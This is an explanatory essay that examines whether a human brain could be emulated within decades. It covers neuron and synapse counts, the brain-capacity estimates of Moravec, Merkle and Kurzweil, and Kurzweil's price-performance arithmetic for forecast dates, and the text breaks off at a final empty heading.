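# Could a human brain be emulated within decades? Kurzweil's projections and the evidence

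## What emulating a brain means

Whole-brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual plan is to preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and respond, and turn the result into software. In science fiction, this is called uploading. Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. The best-known prediction that it will happen within decades comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, who bases his argument on the falling price of computing. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what would count as success.

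### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Its outer membrane has a small voltage across it, which incoming signals push up or down. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the neuron's output fibre. Where the fibre meets another neuron, there is usually a synapse, a junction where the spike releases a chemical that slightly changes the next neuron's voltage. Synapses vary in strength, and some excite the next neuron while others inhibit it.

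Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with use, and neuroscientists call such lasting changes plasticity. Learning and memory depend on plasticity, so learning something slightly changes the brain's physical structure.

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Complete connectomes exist for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. A connectome shows which cells were connected when the animal died, but it doesn't record the electrical signals that passed between them.

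The usual estimate for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has less than a billion. For half a century people believed the total was 100 billion, according to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of the history of cell counting. The lower number came from a newer method that dissolves tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify 86 billion and that the estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the number against complaints about the small sample behind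 it. The dispute hardly matters for forecasting, because the two ends of Goriely's range differ by a factor of about 1.6, and guesses about how much computing one neuron requires differ by far more.

Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) counted synapses under the electron microscope in samples from five young men's brains. They estimated an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, with a standard deviation of 17 percent of that average. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives about 150 trillion, based on some 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. No estimate for the whole brain is as good. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion, but the lower end of that range is below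 Tang's count for the neocortex alone.

Most neurons are quiet most of the time. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus (a region that memory depends on) typically show 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at rest, and some cortical neurons reach 10 or 20 during a task. Many of these recordings come from patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, so they cover few parts of the brain and few people. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a paper on linking brains to computer networks, puts the brain's power use at 15 to 25 watts, about what a dim light bulb draws.

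Computer scientists measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it performs in a second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Japan's K computer, a supercomputer on which one team modelled the cerebellum, could do 11.3 quadrillion per second. Brains don't do this kind of arithmetic, so to state a brain's capacity in FLOP/s, somebody has to decide how many operations represent a spike arriving at a synapse. Much of the disagreement about the brain's computing power comes from that decision.

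### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A laptop can play games written for an old console by running an emulator, a program that mimics the console's low-level functions. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains and distinguished it from simulation. A simulation reproduces only the original's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to them, at some chosen level of detail.

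They also give the distinction in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O(t) its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f turns one state into the next, and g turns a state into behaviour. A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, all within some tolerance. To emulate the brain, it must also have F equal to f once each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain. This extra condition rules out models that have the wrong F but still get the outputs right because their makers chose a clever enough G.

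Taken strictly, the definition would rule out a faithful brain model too. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way the original brain might have.

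Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one woman's diary will reproduce her style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A bigger language model would not fix this, because the diary contains far less information than the brain state behind it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

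So a model's behaviour alone cannot establish that it is an emulation; one has to look at how it works inside. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a floor for this, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". According to their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, such a model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses
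- include a diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which are model neurons with no spatial extent that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold
- run at the timescale of spikes

"Approximately all" means 90 percent of neurons in the full text, but 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume on the website. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a fruit fly model that uses point neurons and wiring from a real connectome. It includes about 127,400 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91 percent, which meets the first threshold but not the second. Whichever threshold applies, the model represents cell types crudely, since it sorts neurons into little more than excitatory and inhibitory.

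Plasticity is not on the list, so a model that never learned anything could pass. A model that passes also isn't necessarily accurate, since Zanichelli and colleagues measure accuracy separately, by how well the model's predictions match a real brain. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sets a much higher standard for what he calls biologically faithful emulation. It requires neurons with many electrical compartments, full growth and pruning of connections, chemical signalling systems that feed back on one another, and a virtual body for the brain to control. He thinks no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically.

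### Three goals that forecasts run together

A prediction that computers will "match the brain" by some year could refer to very different achievements. It might mean only that a machine's speed in FLOP/s will equal an estimate of the brain's capacity. Building such a machine doesn't require scanning a brain, and anyone who accepts the estimate can check the claim against the machine's specifications.

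Emulating a brain might instead mean building a working model of a generic human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "species generic" emulation, and their test requires the model to show the full range of typical human behaviour and be able to learn as humans do. The model need not reproduce a particular person's brain, so its builders could combine data from many people, much as the makers of the first worm connectome, in 1986, pieced it together from several worms.

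Emulating a brain might also mean copying one particular person. Averages over many brains don't help with this, because a person's memories and skills lie in details that differ between brains. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that such an emulation resemble the original brain more than any other brain, and keep most of its memories and skills. How much detail this takes is an open question. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of a brain's network using properties including ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags that alter how proteins work). Schons calls the accuracy needed to preserve someone's identity "absolutely unclear". Whether a perfect copy would be the same person is a separate, philosophical question.

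A team at Fudan University in China has run a network of 86 billion point neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. It used about 14,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip that also runs most AI, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how fast the neurons fired. A forecast in 2005 that a computer would run this many model neurons within twenty years would have come true, though a strict judge might require real-time speed. But even at that speed, the network would not be a working human brain.

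The team had to estimate the network's wiring from brain scans that divided the tissue into cubes 3 millimetres on a side. At the brain's average density, one such cube holds nearly two million neurons. The scans gave probabilities of connection between cubes but didn't show which cells connect to which. The network also has less than a third as many synapses as Tang and colleagues counted in the neocortex alone. After tuning, its simulated blood-oxygen signal correlated at 0.75 with scanner data across the cortex. But that signal is an average over huge numbers of cells, and the team had used scanner data of the same kind for the tuning. This result falls far short of reproducing the full range of human behaviour.

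It is even worse as a copy of a person, although one of the researchers supplied the scan of their own brain, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons. The scan is too coarse to show individual synapses, including those on which that researcher's memories depend.

People also confuse forecasts of human-level AI with forecasts of brain emulation. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, start from random numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. No brain scan or connectome goes into them. Engineers call their structure a "neural network", but Schons says it has very little in common with brain tissue, and he compares such systems to aeroplanes, which fly without the feathers and muscles of birds. He calls language models brain simulations in his guide but says in his essay that they are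 not brain simulators. By the definitions above, they are not emulations, whichever label is used.

AI systems have acquired many human skills without copying a brain, so their success isn't evidence that anyone is close to copying one. AI does help emulation research in a more modest way, by tracing neurons through brain images, a task people once had to do by hand.

There are roughly three views on the prospects for brain emulation. The hardware-trend view, held by Kurzweil, is that the price of computing falls regularly enough to predict when brain-scale machines will arrive, and that knowledge of the brain will keep pace because it grows along the same kind of curve. The engineering view is that people can scan, reconstruct and model a brain part by part without first understanding the whole. On this view, emulation is "a matter of when, not if", as the Allen Institute's *How far are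 we from a human brain simulation* puts it, and is probably a few decades away. The sceptical view is that nobody knows which biological details a working model needs. Sceptics doubt that faster computers or better scans will supply the answer, partly because a worm whose wiring diagram dates from 1986 still has no convincing digital twin.

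## How Moravec and Kurzweil estimate the brain's computing capacity

A trend in the price of computers yields a date for brain-scale machines only if somebody first says how much computing a brain does. Kurzweil has given the figure at various times as 10¹⁴, 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. (10¹⁴ is a hundred trillion, and each step up in the exponent multiplies by ten.)

Researchers estimate the brain's computing capacity in two main ways. In the mechanistic method, they count the brain's parts, usually its synapses, and multiply by the operations needed to model each one. In the functional method, they take a region whose job engineers can already do on a computer, estimate the computing that job needs, and scale up to the whole brain. Kurzweil has used both. The best-known functional estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who started with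 the eye.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball. Some of its cells respond to light, others process their signals, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results down the optic nerve to the brain. Moravec picked it because it is one of the best understood pieces of the nervous system, and because robot-vision programs do some of the same work. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes like this:

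- Each of the million fibres reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there.
- The retina does this about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

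An instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers or storing the result, so it is a looser unit than a FLOP. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of Kurzweil's latest book, calls a "calculation" slippery because one instruction might take one tick of a computer's clock and another six. This variation hardly matters here because the other uncertainties are much larger than a factor of six.

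The often-quoted figure of 75,000 for the last step comes from a later article, Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, which compares weights. He leaves out the light-sensing cells and counts only the tenth of a millimetre of the retina's thickness that holds processing circuitry. He puts this layer's weight at 0.02 grams and divides it into a 1,500-gram brain to get 75,000. Scaling up his retina estimate by this ratio gives 7.5 × 10¹³, which he rounds to 10¹⁴. The two versions agree partly by luck. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The later article makes it two centimetres across but counts a thinner layer, and the two changes roughly cancel out.

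Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹². AI researchers, whose machines ran a million operations a second, thought this figure horribly pessimistic. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose tenfold to 10¹⁴.

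Moravec's 1988 result is hard to reproduce from his later numbers. Going from 10⁹ for the retina to 10¹³ for the brain requires multiplying by 10,000, but the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000.

One of Moravec's two checks on his answer uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and if the retina calculation had given 10¹⁵ instructions per second,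 one three-hundredth would have sounded just as reasonable.

The other check compares the brain's memory with its estimated speed. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers that people find pleasant to use have about the same ratio. This is also weak evidence, because the single byte is a guess and a ratio that suits computer users needn't apply to brains.

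### Counting synapses

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), published a year after *Mind Children*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle gives three estimates that show how much the result depends on the method. For the first, which is mechanistic, he multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses a second each to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations a second.

Merkle then bases an estimate on the retina. He assumes that each of the million optic nerve fibres carries the result of about 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second, so the retina performs 10¹⁰ additions a second. This is ten times Moravec's figure because Moravec assumes the retina updates only ten times a second. The textbook Merkle used put the brain at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² nerve cells, or 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so he estimates that the brain performs between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ additions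 a second.

Merkle's remaining estimate starts from the brain's energy supply. Nerve impulses in insulated fibres jump between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and he calculates that each jump uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If about 10 watts of the brain's power goes to useful work, that allows at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he reasons that a person recognises an image in a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, so he counts one synapse per millimetre. This step looks wrong, because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another. A fibre branches and may contact thousands of other cells, so one impulse can set off many synapses at once. The limit on jumps may be sound, but it doesn't limit synapse operations in the way he needs.

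Merkle concludes that the brain's raw power lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, a thousandfold range.

Kurzweil's early figure came from the same kind of count. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes a hundred trillion connections all computing at once and gives 20 million billion calculations, or 2 × 10¹⁶, as the amount to match. This works out at 200 calculations a second for each connection. A hundred trillion connections is what 100 billion neurons would have with 1,000 connections each, so the full sum is:

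10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

Kurzweil's 1,000 connections per neuron looks low, since the BioNumbers entry gives about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron. His 200 calculations a second per connection looks far too high if a connection computes only when a spike arrives, because the recordings described earlier typically show 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at rest. Multiplying Tang's 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex by one spike a second gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴, close to Moravec's answer. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by Kurzweil's 200 gives 2 × 10¹⁷, more than a thousand times as much.

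The lower result agrees with Moravec's estimate, which comes from an unrelated method, but this agreement doesn't confirm his estimate. It depends on counting a spike's arrival at a synapse as one calculation, and nothing in the sum justifies that. If a model needs 100 operations to handle the arrival, the two estimates no longer agree.

### The case for matching the job

By 2005, when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil was estimating the computing capacity needed to reproduce the brain's functions. In an interview excerpted in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he says it would take 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations a second "to provide a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain". He adds that researchers already have mathematical models of a few dozen regions, including the cerebellum. The book implies the same figure. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity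 is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument, he puts the capacity of all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations a second. With about 6.5 billion people alive then, that is roughly 10¹⁶ each.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowers the figure to 10¹⁴, according to the review in *Will our children become cyborgs?* He had already argued in a 1993 debate with his mentor Marvin Minsky that about 10¹⁴ would be needed "to begin to emulate human intelligence", according to the book highlights in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The review says he doesn't worry much that 10¹⁴ might be too low, because he expects computers to be fast enough to simulate the protein activity in every neuron soon after reaching that speed.

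*Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces a passage in which Kurzweil answers critics who point to the complexity of neurons. He agrees that real neural connections are far more complex than those in artificial neural networks, but he says that what a brain region does is often simpler than the neurons it is made of. A neuron has to stay alive and signal with chemicals. A program that does the same job doesn't, so on this view it can leave out most of the cell's machinery and needs less computation than the complexity of neurons suggests.

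In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gives the example of catching a ball. He says the cerebellum keeps the hand and the ball in the same relative positions as in earlier catches, which is much easier than solving the differential equations for the ball's flight and the catcher's movements. Engineers who found this rule could program it directly, without modelling the billions of cells that carry it out.

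Repetition in the brain's structure would help as well. In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, as summarised in notes by Laub, Kurzweil describes the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each. If they all work in much the same way, engineers need to understand one kind of module and can then run many copies of an efficient version. (He assumes 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, nearly twice the 16 billion that is the usual estimate for the whole cortex.)

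Moravec also argues that the brain can be wasteful. *Rise of the Robots* says that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes a sum that a few hundred neurons, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. This is a good argument about arithmetic, which evolution never selected for, but a weaker one about vision and movement. Moravec bases his estimate on the brain's perceptual abilities, which he himself calls "ultraoptimized" by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution has already made the retina and visual cortex efficient, programmers may not find many shortcuts there.

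He says it would count against his view if computers had enough power to match the whole brain and some animal or human skill still couldn't be programmed, because brains would then have some ability that computers lack. This is a fair test of whether computing power is enough for intelligence in general, but it doesn't test the figure of 10¹⁴ very precisely. A skill might remain unprogrammed for years because nobody has found the right program, and a program that worked might need far less or far more computing than the brain uses.

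### How far the answer moves

The retina calculation assumes that a program which finds edges and movement does what a retina does. A commentary on Moravec at Serendip Studio objects that this is only one of the retina's many tasks. Retinas also adjust to bright and dim light and compare colours, for example, and Moravec's 100 instructions don't cover that work. The commentary also gives a much higher estimate, based on a guess that a neuron processes a million instructions a second, on the grounds that many neurons can send a million signals a second. Neurons send about a thousand at most, so the guess is unfounded, but the objection about the retina's other tasks doesn't depend on it.

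Simulating the retina's cells in detail can take far more computing than reproducing what the retina does. A forum thread that shares its title with Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes an article by John Stevens in the April 1985 issue of *Byte* magazine. Stevens wrote that to fully simulate one retinal nerve cell for a hundredth of a second, a computer would have to solve about 500 simultaneous nonlinear equations 100 times. That is 5 million equations per second. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS, shared among 100 million retinal neurons, gives each neuron 10 instructions per second. Even if solving an equation took only one instruction, which is a large underestimate, the detailed simulation would need 500,000 times as much computing.

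A program can find an edge without solving those equations, so the comparison doesn't refute Moravec. But any function his program leaves out could take a lot of computation, and the amount needed for one function is a poor guide to the amount needed for the rest.

The retina may also not be typical of the brain. Moravec chose it partly because its function is "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries", which makes it easier to study but doesn't make it a representative sample. He has to assume, as he does in another essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, that although most of the brain remains mysterious, its neurons seem to work about as hard as those of the visual system. He may be right, but nobody can check this by the functional method, because there are no programs to compare with the mysterious parts. The cortex also rewires itself as a person learns, and an estimate based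 on a fixed edge detector leaves out any computation this requires.

The estimate also depends on whether one scales by volume or by number of neurons. Scaling by volume assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain does the same amount of computing, although much of that volume is long-distance wiring. Scaling by neurons assumes that every neuron does the same amount. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, so it accounts for 80 percent of the brain's computing when scaling by neurons but 10 percent when scaling by volume. Moravec prefers volume because brain neurons are larger than retinal ones, but this reason applies better to the rest of the brain than to the cerebellum, where neurons are packed more than thirty times as densely.

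The table below shows the retina calculation with other inputs. The last row gives the result if the retina does ten jobs as demanding as edge and motion detection. The number ten is only for illustration.

| Version of the calculation | Operations per second for the retina | Multiplier | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's figures, scaled by weight | 10⁹ | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
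| The same, but weighing the retina's full thickness | 10⁹ | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Scaled by neurons (86 billion to 100 million) | 10⁹ | 860 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Scaled by weight, with Merkle's 100 updates a second | 10¹⁰ | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| The same, with ten jobs in place of one | 10¹¹ | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The highest estimate is almost 9,000 times the lowest, and every input except the ten jobs comes from Moravec, Merkle or a standard neuron count. The figure of 10¹⁴ is a reasonable guess near the middle of a wide range, not a measurement. Moravec claims only that the method can "at least coarsely estimate" the brain's power.

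Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2023, could perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to the same list of highlights from Live Forever Club. That is above every estimate in the table and above Kurzweil's highest figure, so the width of the range no longer matters much if the goal is only to match the brain's estimated raw speed. But AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil as writing in 2005 that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and that understanding its organisation and content, which he calls the software of intelligence, is even more critical.

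### What the figures leave out

All the functional estimates are for a machine that could do what brains do. Dividing Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 per second for each. He says this is probably too few to model an actual neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it estimates the capacity needed for a simulation, as defined earlier, rather than an emulation.

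The difference matters most for copying a particular person. Suppose engineers replaced part of someone's visual cortex with an efficient program for recognising shapes. The program might work as well as the original, but it would not represent individual synapses, so it could not store the changes that experience had made to them. Replacing the whole brain this way might produce something as intelligent as the person but without the person's memories. To keep those memories, a model has to include whichever physical details store them, and the functional method was designed to omit such details.

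The computing required could then be much higher. If every neuron in the brain needed a model like the one Stevens described, scaling his retinal cell up at Moravec's ratio of 75,000 would give about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, even at one operation per equation. There is no reason to think this is the right level of detail either. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power and the Oxford roadmap both give far more careful mechanistic estimates. But this rough calculation shows that someone could accept 10¹⁴ operations a second for human-level abilities and still think that copying a person takes hundreds of thousands of times as much computing.

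## How Kurzweil turns capacity into dates

Kurzweil argues that a forecast can be useful even when two estimates of the brain's capacity differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, because computing gets cheaper at a compound rate and soon makes up the difference. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay that sets out most of his argument, he writes that errors of several orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". He is right if prices fall fast enough and for long enough.

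### Better tools and new paradigms

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. An exponential quantity grows by the same factor in every period, such as doubling each year, while a linear one grows by a fixed amount. Kurzweil thinks most forecasters wrongly assume that progress will continue at its current pace.

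He puts the idea into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and let W be what people know about building computers:

V = c₁W,  dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes speed proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to speed, since faster computers help people learn how to build better ones. Combining them gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is exponential growth:

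W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil then adds money. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The equations don't prove much, because the exponential follows from the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed. If improvements get harder to find, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of speed, then speed rises with the square of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil points out that slightly stronger feedback makes knowledge reach infinity on a particular date, which he finds hard to believe in a world of finite matter and energy. Choosing between these versions requires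 looking at the historical record.

Kurzweil says each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. A new method then takes over and growth continues. He calls each method a paradigm and counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

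### The price record

The evidence for the law is a chart of price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. The 2001 version covers 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that processed the 1890 US census, and shows how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000. Kurzweil found that the points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

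He fitted the points with this formula, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The formula's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil starts the chart in 1939, when the era of programmable computers began, because earlier machines are harder to compare. He also changes the unit to calculations per second per 2023 dollar. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay assessing his forecasts, identifies the first and last machines as Konrad Zuse's Z2 and Google's TPU v5e, a chip for running AI. In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil gives their values as 0.000007 and 130 billion. That is an almost 20-quadrillion-fold gain, or 54 doublings in 84 years, with an average of about nineteen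 months per doubling.

Kurzweil isn't always careful with the latest figures. In a 2024 TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he adds an Nvidia chip that delivers half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, and puts the total gain at 75 quadrillion times. He repeats that total on the radio programme Science Friday but ends the comparison with the Google chip, which supports only about a quarter of the gain, a difference of two doublings.

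A larger problem is that computing has improved more slowly since 2005 than Kurzweil expected. He writes in the 2024 book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That works out to one doubling every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. His old formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is about twenty times the gain he reports.

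### The arithmetic of a forecast

To turn a price trend into a date, one needs a target, a starting point and a doubling time:

years to target = log₂(target ÷ present capacity) × doubling time

The number of doublings needed to reach a target is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting capacity. Kurzweil's formula gives 4.9 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. His target of 10¹⁶ is about 205,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings. If each doubling takes a year, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in late 2022 or 2023. At sixteen months each, the date moves to around 2029, and at two and a half years each, to 2049.

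A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's capacity shifts the projected date by about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is ten years if the doubling time is one year and 25 years if it is two and a half. Errors in the capacity and the trend compound, because the shift is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

Kurzweil's own figures differ by this same factor of 1,000. He estimates that reproducing what the brain's regions do takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In the 2005 appendix, he estimates that modelling the important behaviour of every neuron and connection takes 10¹⁹, based on 100 events a second at each of 10¹⁴ connections and 1,000 calculations per event. By his formula, $1,000 buys this much computing in about 2031, only eight years after it buys 10¹⁶, because he assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

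### The dates

Kurzweil's dates vary slightly between sources, and even within one book. In an article for Scientific American, he writes that a $1,000 computer will match the brain's processing power by around 2020. He told Forbes in 2005 that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020, basing this on the semiconductor industry's projections. But the appendix to his book of the same year gives 2023, and his formula gives only about 10¹⁵ for 2020. The difference is small, because his curve rises tenfold in about three years.

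The main forecasts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) are:

- supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by 2020
- a detailed understanding of how all the brain's regions work within two decades, and effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s
- a computer that passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it can't tell it from a person
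- the Singularity, a period of change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, in 2045

A timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche gives 2025 as the year computers will simulate the entire human brain. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps his predicted dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity.

None of these dates is for copying a particular person. Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes doing that by mapping every connection and chemical concentration in the brain, then building a computer model that includes the person's memories. He thought the best way to scan the brain would be to send billions of nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells, through its capillaries. He expected the technology by around 2030, so scanning living people could hardly begin before the 2030s. But he also says that people will be able to map the brain completely and recreate it in computers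 by the "third decade" of the century, the 2020s. Presumably that would mean cutting up and scanning the brains of dead people, a method he considered feasible in principle but too slow.

The date of 2045 has little to do with emulation. AI Impacts reconstructs the reasoning as follows. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and the world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then add 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains together. The argument includes no reason for setting the threshold at a billion rather than, say, a million.

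### Brain data and brain models

Kurzweil agrees that fast hardware isn't enough, so he also has to argue that knowledge of the brain will arrive in time. He claims in the 2005 book that the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanning doubles every year. According to the AI Impacts reconstruction, he says the same about the size of databases of brain scans and models. He also claims that researchers turn new data into working models with only a short delay.

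Kurzweil's main example of that last step is Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system. Watts built it from studies of particular cell types and their connections, and it could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil counts several hundred regions in the brain, so the few dozen that had models in 2005 were a small fraction.

Kurzweil often compares brain research with the Human Genome Project. He says that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many thought that finishing would take a century or more. At that rate it would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed doubled every year, it would have taken a little over thirteen. The project was planned to take fifteen years and finished slightly early.

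The comparison works for scanning, which has measurable units and a definite end. A laboratory can say what fraction of a brain it has imaged, just as the genome project could count letters. The comparison works much less well for models. The date formula needs a target and a present value, but nobody has a unit for understanding the brain or knows how much understanding a working model requires. Twice as much data may not produce twice as much insight. Counting modelled regions doesn't help much, because a model that locates sounds may still leave out most of what the auditory system does. AI Impacts similarly complains that Kurzweil suggests the software will develop quickly but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. His dates for brain models are therefore much less well supported than his dates for computers, although he presents one law for both.

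### What $1,000 buys

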